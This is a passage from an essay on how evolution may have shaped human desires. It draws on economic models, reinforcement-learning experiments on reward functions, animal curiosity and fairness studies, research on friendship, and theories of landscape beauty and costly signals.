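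The F in the formula doesn't have to mean that people also want reproductive success as such. F depends on the action and the circumstances, and Rayo and Robson note that the same utility could be written in terms of those alone. They also admit that desires are not the only possible solution. In principle, animals could be born knowing the facts or have a fixed response to every situation. They find both unrealistic, at least in full, and suggest that we may have desires instead because of a harmless accident of history.

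Another difficulty is that a creature that wanted only offspring would have very few to learn from. Robson has made this argument in several papers. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) writes that offspring are the final good and consumption only an intermediate one, but that anyone who judged their choices by the offspring they produced would be relying on a tiny sample.

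Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. An individual who doesn't know the probabilities tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and flips a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The options tie with probability 4/9, and half of those coin flips favour A. The individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and so commits to the worse option a third of the time.

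An individual born preferring A always chooses A and averages 5/3 offspring, while those who choose B average 4/3. After the trial, experimenters choose A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so they average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring. This is less than 5/3, so people who like A without being able to say why will become more common relative to the experimenters.

The options a creature faces might be foods or places to live, and no inherited taste could cover every new one. Liking food in general gets around this, because meals come far more often than children, so the creature can learn sooner which options are good. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, models someone choosing repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. A suitable utility function, combined with a simple rule of thumb, lets them adapt quickly to the actual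 odds without any beliefs about probabilities.

In the other paper, Robson compares such a utility function to the scores in Deep Blue, a chess program. The program could look only a few moves ahead, so it gave each piece and position a score that could be estimated from many complete games. A player who values a rook doesn't need to see how it will lead to checkmate. But unlike a chess player, who wants the rook in order to win, people can like food without any further aim.

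These models of what selection could favour assume that behaviour comes from maximising a utility function. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, such as work on specialised mental modules and quick rules of thumb. If most behaviour comes from such rules, the models may make our desires look more orderly than they are.

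### Simulated animals that want water and novelty

Computer scientists have looked for useful desires by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function specifies how much reward each situation gives. Programmers usually write a reward function to match the task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead searched through thousands of them in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They scored each simulated animal on a separate measure of fitness, which the animal never saw, to find which reward function led to the highest score.

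In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up only when it ate, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, because larger ones could keep an animal so busy drinking that it ate too little. Water was only a means to food, yet the most successful animals had an innate reason to seek it, though each still had to learn where its water was.

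In a second experiment, the animal could find food only by opening boxes, and for the first half of its life the boxes were empty. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a higher reward for being hungry with a box half open than for being hungry with both boxes shut. Animals with this reward function spent their early lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it, while animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning.

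A later paper by the same group, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated bird in a small maze with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and when it had eaten, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward function could include a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird hadn't done recently in the same place. The researchers averaged the results over 200 runs of 10,000 steps each:

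| Reward for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and novelty (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

The bird that wanted only worms did far worse than one that wanted nothing. It planned its route from what it had seen, but its model of the world couldn't represent that worms move. It kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. Wanting novelty made it go on to the next corridor. The bird still needed some reward for eating, or it would have walked past the worms.

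The researchers built worlds in which exploring is useful and included novelty among the possible rewards, so it isn't very surprising that rewarding novelty helped. They also compared reward functions directly rather than letting them evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) comes closer to natural selection by simulating a population of animals that inherit their reward functions and have more children if they keep up their energy. Still, the maze shows how badly a single sensible goal can serve an animal with a poor model of its world. Singh and colleagues add that with long enough lives, a stable world and a good enough way of learning, a simple reward for fitness would eventually lead to the best behaviour too.

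### Curiosity

Real animals also want novelty, and curiosity is a good test of these ideas because information is obviously useful. An ideal planner wouldn't need to be curious, because it would look behind a rock only when the chance of finding something useful justified the effort.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's reward system, thinks that people, especially when they are young, don't plan well enough to work out everything that would help them get what they want. If exploring usually helps someone get what they want, they will often do better if they want to explore for its own sake. They will sometimes explore when there is nothing to gain, but they won't miss out because they didn't think of exploring or couldn't be bothered. He applies the same reasoning to play, avoiding injury and wanting other people's approval.

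The creature in Samuelson and Swinkels's model acts perfectly on its beliefs and goes wrong only because those beliefs are bad. Byrnes adds that people often fail to act even on correct beliefs. He gives the example of people who can't feel pain because of leprosy or a condition present from birth. They are often remarkably careless about injuries, even when they know they will suffer for it later, because knowing this doesn't motivate them as pain would.

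Psychologists used to have a simpler explanation of curiosity. In the theory of the American psychologist Clark Hull, animals start with a few basic drives, such as hunger and thirst, and come to like other things by associating them with food or relief. An animal would then explore because exploring had led to food. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that turned psychologists against this view:

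- Under some conditions, hungry rats explore a new space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one.
- Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward.
- Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it pays.
- A learned reward fades unless it keeps leading to the original one, but the appeal of exploring lasts without any such reminder.

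Exploring seems to be innately rewarding, like satisfying hunger, so a child who comes to love its mother because she brings food is a poor model for curiosity. The desire to explore is instrumental only in the sense that evolution favored it because it helped creatures leave offspring. No individual had to value exploring as a means to something else before valuing it for itself.

To test whether curious animals are after something useful, researchers have offered them information they can't use. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, let monkeys gamble for water. The monkeys could choose to find out early whether they had won, but knowing early didn't change the result.

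A gamble that pays 200 drops of water half the time is worth 100 drops on average, whether the monkey learns the outcome now or has to wait. A monkey that wanted only water should therefore prefer a gamble worth 110 drops, even if it has to wait to learn the outcome of that one. The monkeys in the experiment reliably gave up water to find out early.

Mice also seek information they can't use, according to a July 2026 study described in *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026). The mice could choose to smell an odour that signalled whether water was coming. They chose it although it didn't change what they got, and even when they had to give up some water for it. The researchers also recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in decisions. According to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, the activity of about 20 percent of the neurons there depended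 on whether the mouse expected information.

In both species, this brain region represents the value of information differently from the value of water. Blanchard and colleagues found no systematic tendency for the monkeys' neurons there to combine the two values, although the monkeys clearly weighed information against water when they chose. This is some evidence that information isn't just a stand-in for water, but it isn't decisive, because a brain could also keep separate track of something the animal wanted only as a means.

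The monkeys might have wanted good news rather than knowledge, since a cue that means "water is coming" could become pleasant in itself once a monkey has learned to associate it with water. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, studied where monkeys looked when looking earned them nothing. They found that the monkeys wanted to reduce their uncertainty and also liked looking at cues that signaled a reward. So part, but not all, of what looks like curiosity may be a learned attraction to good news.

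It's also possible that the animals never grasped that the information was useless, since information in the wild is usually useful. *A neural network for information seeking* (2019), another study in which monkeys strongly preferred useless information, points out that this preference probably helps in natural environments. An animal that likes to resolve uncertainty will probably learn better when doing so helps it get rewards.

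We can't explain to a monkey that a cue is useless, but people can recognize that information is useless and still want it. Many would love to know who Jack the Ripper was, even though they don't expect to do anything with the answer.

### Knowing more without wanting less

The models imply that selection would not favor giving an appetite to a creature that understood its situation perfectly. But a creature that already had an appetite might keep it even after gaining that understanding.

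Go back to the creature with y = 1/3, which liked eating because its ancestors misjudged their chances without food. Suppose that it learns the truth, that q is always 1/3. Its estimated gain is now exactly right: δ = p − 1/3. It still accepts whenever y + δ > 0, which now means whenever

1/3 + p − 1/3 > 0,

or p > 0. So it always eats, even when the food is very dangerous, and its chance of success falls from 52.5% to 50%. With the same knowledge and no appetite, it would succeed 55.6% of the time. Learning the truth has made it less successful at reproducing, because its appetite is still correcting for an error it no longer makes.

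If all its descendants had this knowledge too, selection would reduce their appetite over generations, since those with weaker appetites would reproduce more. But nothing in the model makes a living creature's appetite shrink when its beliefs improve.

The creature does better by its own standards when it always eats. Its expected utility is then 0.83, with 0.5 from reproducing and 0.33 from eating. If it ate only when eating improved its chances of reproducing, it would have more offspring, but its expected utility would fall to 0.78, with 0.56 from reproducing and 0.22 from eating.

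Some desires may have evolved because they resist information. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why so many people fear snakes, even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, while few fear mushrooms. They imagine a swamp that may contain poisonous snakes. If it does, each crossing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the traveller notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will probably fall ill, survive and stop eating it, whereas someone who wrongly thinks the swamp safe gets no warning and keeps crossing until a bite kills them. So selection should favour a fear of snakes that persists even when a person believes they have good information.

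Samuelson and Swinkels suggest treating such feelings as evidence. If a pregnant woman craves an unusual food, it may well contain something the fetus needs, even if nobody knows what. Someone who feels like putting on twenty pounds before winter can reasonably discount the feeling because famine is less likely than it used to be. A feeling treated as evidence matters only until better evidence is available. But people don't treat most of their desires as evidence about reproduction, and Samuelson and Swinkels say we needn't conclude that sex must be good for us because it is fun.

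A reflection procedure that tells people more changes their estimates (δ in Samuelson and Swinkels's model), but this alone doesn't change y. Someone whose adviser supplied every useful fact when it was needed would have no practical need for curiosity, but might still want to know who Jack the Ripper was. To remove that curiosity, the procedure would also need a rule that sets y to zero wherever the liking evolved to make up for ignorance. In the model, a creature treated this way would want only to survive and reproduce.

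## Did friendship and fairness begin as strategies for gaining from others?

The creatures in these models had to cope with food, water and gambles, but not with one another. Other people are harder to deal with than food because they remember how they were treated. Friends spend time and money on each other, and people with a sense of fairness sometimes turn down money they could have kept. Most evolutionary explanations of this behaviour start from what our ancestors gained in return.

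### Returning favours

The American biologist Robert Trivers worked out the best-known explanation. His paper *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) gives the example of a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps. A rescuer has a one in twenty chance of drowning with him. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from taking the risk. But if the rescuer later falls in and the other man jumps in after him, each has faced a one in twenty risk twice, or about one in ten in total, instead of a one in two risk once.

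Trading favours creates an opportunity to cheat. Suppose that in each round two people can do each other a favour that costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, and that after each round they meet again with probability w. A reciprocator helps at first and stops helping anyone who doesn't help back. Two reciprocators each gain b − c per round, for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. Someone who cheats a reciprocator gains b once and then nothing. Reciprocating therefore pays if

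(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

which simplifies to w > c/b.

If a favour takes 1 from the giver and gives 4 to the receiver, reciprocating does better than cheating only when the chance of meeting again is above ¼. When that chance is 0.9, a reciprocator can expect 3/0.1 = 30 from another reciprocator, while a cheat gets 4. When it is 0.2, the reciprocator can expect 3/0.8 = 3.75 and the cheat still gets 4, so cheating does better.

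The first reciprocators would have had a hard time, since each one loses 1 to every cheat it meets. In this example, with w = 0.9, they do better than cheats only once they make up more than one in 27 of the population. Tooby and Cosmides (1996) suggest a way round this in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*. They point out that many helpful acts leave the helper no worse off, such as letting a lost companion follow you back to camp. If the companion rewards this, the helper has a reason to do it again, and an exchange can start without anyone making a sacrifice first.

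The condition w > c/b doesn't depend on what the two people want. They might return favours only to get more of them, but Trivers thought selection had given people emotions that keep the exchange going, such as liking, gratitude, guilt, and anger at cheats. A grateful person returns a favour without having to think about the next one. Like parents' love for their children, gratitude then has an evolutionary function without being psychologically instrumental.

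### Friends who don't keep accounts

Someone who helped friends only to be repaid would need to keep track of who owed what. The psychologist Margaret Clark and her colleagues found that friends tend not to keep track. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship*, describe several of the experiments. In one, pairs of people worked on a joint task for a reward, which they could split equally or according to how much each had done. Strangers typically used pens of different colours so that they could see who had contributed what, while friends generally chose not to. In another, a light showed what the partner was contributing, and strangers checked it much more often than friends did. People hoping for a close relationship liked a partner more if the partner didn't return a favour.

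The stakes in such experiments are small, and friends, unlike strangers in a laboratory, can expect favours to even out over the years. So friends may still notice a large and lasting imbalance, but they don't seem to treat each favour as a debt.

Tooby and Cosmides also note that many people get angry when they first hear that friendship is an exchange of favours. Insisting on repaying a favour at once suggests that one isn't really a friend, and buying a friend's car feels awkward. Tooby and Cosmides think the theory of exchange describes how people behave when they don't trust each other much, and that friendship evolved to solve a different problem. On their view, these reactions aren't a pretence that hides the real accounting.

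### The Banker's Paradox

Bankers prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, because those who need it most are the least likely to pay it back. Tooby and Cosmides call this the Banker's Paradox and think our ancestors faced a version of it. A hunter-gatherer with a broken leg needs help more than ever, but is also less likely to survive to return the help. A companion who helped only to get favours later would do better to help somebody healthy.

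One solution is to be hard to replace. For example, a woman has two companions in trouble and can save only one. The first brings her 10 units of meat a month, but if he died, other hunters would make up 9. The second is worth only 6 units to her, but he is the only one who speaks the neighbours' language. She would lose 1 unit if the hunter died and 6 if the interpreter died, so she does better to save the interpreter, even though he contributes less.

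Tooby and Cosmides inferred that selection should have favoured people who wanted others to value them for their distinctive qualities. Such people would look for company in which their talents were scarce, and would resent a newcomer with the same talents. These traits sound familiar, but Tooby and Cosmides acknowledged that they knew of no experiments on them.

Another solution is to have friends who care what happens to you. In good times, it is hard to tell these friends from people who merely enjoy your company. Tooby and Cosmides think this is why people are so deeply moved by help in a crisis and say they will never forget who gave it. They also suggest that because modern life spares people such crises, many are unsure whether anyone is really committed to them.

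Once one person cares about another, the feeling can grow on both sides. If you would take risks to save me, I have a strong interest in keeping you alive, which gives you a stronger interest in keeping me alive. A weak preference, or even an oath of friendship, could be enough to start this process.

Attachment might work better than calculation. A calculating companion may reconsider and leave when you break your leg, while an attached one stays. People have time for only a few close friends, so they should choose attached ones, and anyone who wants to be chosen has to offer similar attachment. For this reason, Tooby and Cosmides expect people to take spontaneous pleasure in helping their friends without seeking anything in return.

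But someone who only looked devoted would do even better, since they could collect the benefits of friendship and leave when a friend broke a leg. If people can't tell fake devotion from real, fake friends should eventually displace real ones.

### When does unselfishness pay?

The economists Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, review models in which people act on their preferences, but only their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. In these models, whether selection favours people who care only about their own material payoff depends largely on who meets whom and whether people can recognise each other's preferences.

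In one of the models they review, by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth, two people each choose how much effort to put into a shared activity. Someone who puts in x while the partner puts in y receives

(b − x)x + cxy.

Let b = 30 and c = ½. Because c is positive, each person's effort makes the other's more productive. Now suppose that some people are altruists who care about their partner's payoff a third as much as their own, and that everyone can see who is an altruist. Working out the best effort for each person gives these results:

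| Person | Partner | Person's effort | Person's material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 20 | 400 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 21.8 | 401.7 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 20.5 | 418.4 |
| Altruist | Altruist | 22.5 | 421.9 |

A single altruist in a selfish population earns 401.7, slightly more than the 400 that selfish people earn with each other. Selfish partners know the altruist will work harder, so they gain by working harder too. Once altruists are common, a selfish newcomer earns 418.4 while the altruists earn 421.9. Altruism can therefore spread and last, although nobody is altruistic in order to earn more.

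If people can't recognise altruists, the advantage disappears. The selfish partner then expects another selfish person and puts in 20. The altruist puts in 21.7 and earns 397.2, less than 400. In a large population where people meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, selfish people do better than altruists.

If c is negative, one person's effort makes the other's less productive, as when two people gather scarce berries from the same bushes. The model then favours spite over kindness, even when people can see each other's preferences. Spiteful people will accept a loss to make their partner worse off. Alger and Weibull suggest that hunting big game, where hunters need each other's efforts, could have sustained more altruism than gathering did.

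Unselfishness can spread without anyone recognising it if people with the same preferences tend to meet, for instance because they grew up in the same family or village. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, show that selection then favours people who maximise

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff to someone who does x while their partner does y, and π(x, x) is what that person would get if the partner also did x. The weight κ measures how much they care about the second payoff. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality, because asking "what if everyone did this?" resembles Immanuel Kant's test of a moral rule.

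In the long run, κ comes to equal the degree to which similar people tend to meet each other. Suppose a favour takes 1 from the giver and gives 4 to the recipient. Doing it changes the giver's utility by 4κ − 1, so people do it if κ is above ¼. For siblings who may share a rare dominant gene, κ comes to equal ½, so they do the favour. Among people who meet entirely at random, κ falls to zero and nobody does it.

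Close friends don't meet at random, and they learn a great deal about each other, so friendship is one of the likelier settings for unselfish preferences to have evolved. But friendship also gives people a reason to fake devotion. Some economists have argued that blushing and uncontrollable anger are hard to fake and so reveal what a person is like. Alger and Weibull don't consider the question settled, and think more models should include both honest people and mimics.

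### Choosing sides

If attachment matters because it predicts who will stay, people should pay close attention to how much their friends value them. The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban found that they do, although their explanation involves quarrels rather than injuries such as a broken leg.

The side with more supporters often wins a human conflict. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that friendship evolved partly as a way of assembling supporters in advance. Supporting people differs from trading with them, because a person can trade with two people at once, but when those two fall out, helping one means harming the other. In the simplest model, each of three players names one of the others. Two who name each other get ½ each, and the one left out loses 1. Knowing who will name them back therefore matters more to a player than how clever or generous that person is.

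DeScioli and Kurzban therefore expected people to rank their friends, to hide the ranking, and to base it on where they thought they stood in each friend's own ranking. They questioned 54 students, 49 people in a Philadelphia park and 182 people online. Everyone listed their ten best friends in order, excluding relatives and romantic partners, and divided 100 points among them according to closeness. The friend ranked first got nearly a quarter of the points. When people imagined that their friends would see the points, they divided them more evenly.

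The participants also rated each friend on such things as similarity, caring, intelligence and the benefits they got from the friendship. In all three groups, the best predictor of how highly participants ranked a friend was how highly they thought that friend ranked them. With the other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in this perceived rank multiplied the odds of a higher ranking by 5.4 among the students, 2.2 in the park and 3.4 online. For benefits received, the multipliers were between 1.6 and 1.8.

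So benefits do matter to some extent, even though friends don't count favours. But the result about rankings may simply reflect people's assumption that the friends they like best also like them best. DeScioli and Kurzban acknowledge that they measured people's beliefs, which are probably often wrong, and didn't test whether changing those beliefs would change the rankings. Their finding would also fit Tooby and Cosmides's account, in which people come to value those who value them. It can't show whether our ancestors needed friends more for support in quarrels or for help when injured.

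### Partners who share

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013) that choosing partners could also have led to fairness. When people can choose whom to work with, those who take too much lose their partners, and those who take too little get less than they could have.

Suppose two people catch 10 fish together and one of them divides the catch. The other can accept the offer or find a new partner, which takes as much time as catching 1 fish. Each person in the new pair is equally likely to be the divider, so someone who leaves can expect 5 fish on average, or 4 after subtracting the fish lost to searching. They will therefore leave if offered 2 fish but stay if offered 4. Offers get closer to half as new partners become easier to find.

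The even split depends on both people having equally good alternatives. Someone who catches twice as many fish could hold out for more, and many people would consider that fair. Someone whose partner had nowhere else to go could also hold out for more, but many people would call that exploitation. The argument better explains why selection might favour a preference for equal division among equals than why people object when the strong use their advantage.

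Baumard and colleagues argue that the safest way to get a reputation for fairness is to care about fairness. They don't think people are fair in order to attract partners, because others watch us for years and gossip about what they see, and a person who calculated when to be fair would sooner or later slip up.

### Turning down money

Psychologists and economists often measure this concern with the ultimatum game. As *Inequity aversion in dogs* explains, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers.

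The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wrote down a utility function for such people in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For a player who receives x while the other player receives y, it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

α measures how much the player dislikes getting less than the other player, and β measures how much they dislike getting more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α.

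Suppose the proposer has $10 and offers $2. If the responder accepts, they end up $6 behind the proposer. For a responder with α = 1, accepting has a utility of 2 − 1 × 6 = −4. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and has a utility of 0, so this responder rejects the offer and gives up $2. They would accept only offers of at least $3.33. A responder with α = ¼ gets a utility of 2 − ¼ × 6 = 0.5 from accepting and takes the money.

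Equality is part of the utility function here, as "she lives" was in Yudkowsky's example, so on this description it is a terminal value. But the formula only describes choices, and people may reject offers for other reasons. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* discusses an experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues in which some offers came from a computer. Adults rejected unequal offers more often when a person made them, which suggests that they cared about how the person was treating them. But they also rejected many of the computer's offers, which dislike of inequality between people can't explain, because nobody would have received the larger share. *Inequity aversion in dogs* cites research suggesting that some children reject offers out of spite.

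It is also unclear why selection would have produced this particular utility function. Alger and Weibull listed the evolutionary foundations of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion among the questions researchers had yet to examine.

### Cucumbers and grapes

If a dislike of unequal treatment evolved to support cooperation, other cooperative animals might have it too. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys do. Two monkeys sat side by side and traded tokens with an experimenter for food. When both got cucumber, they usually kept trading. When one got a grape for the same token, the other more often refused to trade or to eat the cucumber, and sometimes threw it at the experimenter.

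The experiment became famous, but it had weaknesses. Brosnan and de Waal based their result on five monkeys, all female. The monkeys also refused more often when the researchers put the grape in an empty enclosure next door, as Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. They may simply have wanted the grape they could see. Refusing also didn't make the outcome fairer. In the ultimatum game, rejecting a low offer leaves both players with nothing, but a monkey that refuses its cucumber ends up even further behind the one with the grape.

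Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2019 the review *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* listed positive reports for macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs, and several more for capuchins. But two other teams, one testing seven capuchins and the other six, had found no effect, and a study of bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans had found none either.

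To settle the matter, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse food. The data covered 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Converted into odds, their main results were:

| Comparison | Studies | Odds of refusing multiplied by | 95% interval |
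|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 23 | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 23 | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Better food given to a partner, against better food only on show | 17 | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

Animals refused more often when they could see something better, but whether a partner got it made no detectable difference. Disappointment explains this pattern more simply than a sense of unfairness. There is too little data on capuchins alone to conclude much. The estimate for the first comparison is 1.45, but the interval runs from 0.75 to 2.66, so a fairly large effect remains possible. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out the dog studies, which mostly measure how long a dog keeps obeying commands and often find an effect.

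Bonobos may be an exception. Earlier researchers tested whether chimpanzees were disappointed in the experimenter by sometimes having a machine hand out the food. The chimpanzees refused more often when a human did it, whether or not a partner was present. Radovanović and colleagues repeated this experiment and a version of the token exchange with six bonobos from one zoo. In both experiments the bonobos refused more often when they were worse off than a partner, and disappointment in a human couldn't explain it. But the machine experiment only partly matched what inequity aversion predicts, and in the token exchange the bonobos refused only 57 times in 1,138 trials. The sample is also too small and narrow to outweigh the larger analysis.

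The evidence that capuchins return favours is more consistent. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?* (2025) notes that experiments have repeatedly confirmed that these monkeys share food with those who shared with them, whereas results on inequity vary with minor details of the experiment or housing. A monkey can apparently exchange favours without caring about equality.

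### Inherited, learned or both?

Children seem to mind inequality, and comparing them across societies gives some idea of what they have to learn. For *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair saw how an apparatus would divide some sweets between them, then pulled one handle to accept the division or another to reject it, in which case neither child got any.

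By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting offers that gave them one sweet and the other child four. Only children in Canada, Uganda and the United States also came to reject offers that gave them four and the other child one, and they did so at a later age.

Children in such different places dislike getting less than others that selection probably helped produce the dislike. Experience could also contribute, because children everywhere have siblings or playmates who try to take more than their share. The dislike of getting more than others seems to depend much more on what a society teaches. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* (2025) cites evidence that infants as young as four months already expect people to divide things equally, but infants can expect equality without caring about it.

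Turning down four sweets to avoid getting more than another child is a poor strategy for getting sweets. But the other child was sitting opposite, so the wish to look fair may have played a part. If so, what looks like a terminal value in these children was partly a means to approval.

Friendships can also literally begin as means to other ends. Tooby and Cosmides observe that people who meet regularly to do business soon look for signs that the relationship is more than business. A shop owner might start having lunch with a supplier to get better prices, and find years later that she looks forward to the lunches. Selection may have given her the capacity for attachment, but she became attached to this supplier by getting to know him, which she did at first only for the better prices.

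If the supplier retires, he can no longer give her one. If he then becomes seriously ill, he may never be able to do anything for her again. Someone who wanted only favours would have no reason to visit him. But DeScioli and Kurzban note that people seem to help their friends even when those friends probably can't repay them.

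## Is the sense of beauty an adaptation or an accident?

It is easier to see how friends helped our ancestors stay alive than what anyone gained from enjoying a view, a feather or a song. Some researchers think these pleasures led people to good land and healthy mates. Others think they are accidents of how tastes evolve, or of how brains process sights and sounds. If they are accidents, they are exceptions to the third step of the emptying argument, that nearly all human values began as means.

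### Good places to live

The American ecologist Gordon Orians studied how blackbirds choose their habitat, then wondered whether people have similar inclinations. He developed the idea with Judith Heerwagen. *Habitat selection and human aesthetic responses to flowers* (Hůla and Flegr, 2021) describes Orians and Heerwagen's theory that people evolved to find a place beautiful if it had food, fresh water and shelter and was easy to navigate. An approaching storm requires attention at once, blossom is a sign of what the season will bring, and a lake is likely to provide water for years. A family that settled by a lake because it looked lovely would have done as well as one that had calculated how much water it needed.

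The more specific savanna hypothesis holds that people everywhere like open grassland with scattered trees because our ancestors lived in such places, where they could both see predators coming and hide from them. Orians argued that the grounds of English country houses were an unconscious attempt to recreate the savanna. Discover's *The Natural History of Art* reports that a British aristocrat was horrified by this suggestion and replied that the aim had been to bring out the natural character of the English countryside. The aristocrat's family had done so by cutting down forests to open up the view and adding water holes, which made the land more like a savanna.

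Balling and Falk (1982) showed people slides of five kinds of landscape and asked how much they would like to live in each. Young schoolchildren preferred savanna to the other four. From mid-adolescence on, people liked familiar landscapes just as much, which suggested an inborn taste that experience modifies. *Evolutionary Influence on Human Landscape Preference* (Falk and Balling, 2010) reports a later test in the rainforest belt of Nigeria. Participants overwhelmingly chose savanna as the best place to live, though many had never known any landscape but rainforest.

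Landscape preferences differ between groups. For *Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?*, Hägerhäll, Ode Sang and colleagues (2018) made nine computer images of one landscape, varying only how hilly it was and how densely plants covered it. They showed every pair of images to 140 people and asked which place they would rather live in. Two groups of Swedish students most liked the image with moderate hills and moderate vegetation. Their preference for semi-open land was statistically clear only among students of landscape architecture, who had studied theories of this kind. Five indigenous groups, from Malaysia, Suriname, Colombia and East Timor, all preferred the densest vegetation.

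Moura, Ferreira Júnior and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of the Evolutionary Past on the Mind*, asked 321 Brazilians how much they liked photographs of six natural landscapes and a city. They left out water, which people enjoy wherever it is, and evened out the blue of the skies. The average scores out of 10 were:

| Participants | Rainforest | Savanna |
|---|---|---|
| 189 city students | 8.9 | 7.4 |
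| 50 people living in savanna-like scrub | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| 82 people living near seasonal forest | 8.9 | 7.5 |

None of the three groups lived in rainforest, so familiarity can't explain the result. Moura and colleagues suspect that Brazilian media coverage of the Amazon might explain it.

These studies don't all measure enjoyment of beauty. One of the indigenous groups heard the question as "On which land do you want to build your house?", and someone who lives off the land will think about food and firewood before answering. In three of the five groups, more than half the people preferred the image most like the place where they grew up, compared with fewer than a tenth of the Swedes. The indigenous groups may have been choosing a useful place rather than a beautiful one. But the same doubt applies to the Nigerian result, which is the best evidence for the savanna hypothesis.

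Flowers are a further test. Orians and Heerwagen thought people like them as a sign of future food. Hůla and Flegr reasoned that people should then like fruit even more, since fruit is already food. Nearly 2,800 people rated photographs of Czech plants and liked them equally in flower and in fruit. More than 700 others rated plants from the African savanna and preferred the flowers. A third group, who had to choose between flowers and fruit, also preferred flowers.

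This is awkward for the theory, but a defender could use Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which selection gives us strong desires for things whose value we would otherwise misjudge, rather than for the most useful things. A hungry person doesn't need a sense of beauty to see the value of a ripe plum, but without one might easily walk past plum blossom and forget where the tree was. The problem is that the theory can then explain a preference for either flowers or fruit.

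A liking for water and greenery could still be an adaptation, even if a universal preference for savanna now looks doubtful. It is also hard to find people whose taste in scenery hasn't been influenced by pictures. In the 1990s the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid commissioned polls on what people in various countries wanted in a painting, and found that many wanted much the same landscape, with trees and water. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that most Kenyans polled had calendars at home, and thought they had acquired a European taste from the pictures. The philosopher Denis Dutton asked why calendars all over the world show such landscapes in the first place.

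### Signals that are hard to fake

Charles Darwin thought that peahens simply have a taste for the beautiful and that peacocks evolved to satisfy it. His contemporary Alfred Russel Wallace thought bright feathers were a sign of vigour. *Darwin Versus Wallace* (Davis and Arnocky, 2022) says that most evolutionary psychologists have followed Wallace.

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a tail can be a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap. Suppose a long tail attracts enough mates to give a male three extra offspring, but the burden of carrying it means one fewer for a strong male and four fewer for a weak one. Overall, a strong male gains two offspring by growing the tail and a weak male would lose one, so only strong males grow long tails. A female who likes long tails will get a strong mate without knowing anything about strength. If the burden meant only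 one fewer offspring for either male, both would grow the tail and she couldn't use it to tell them apart.

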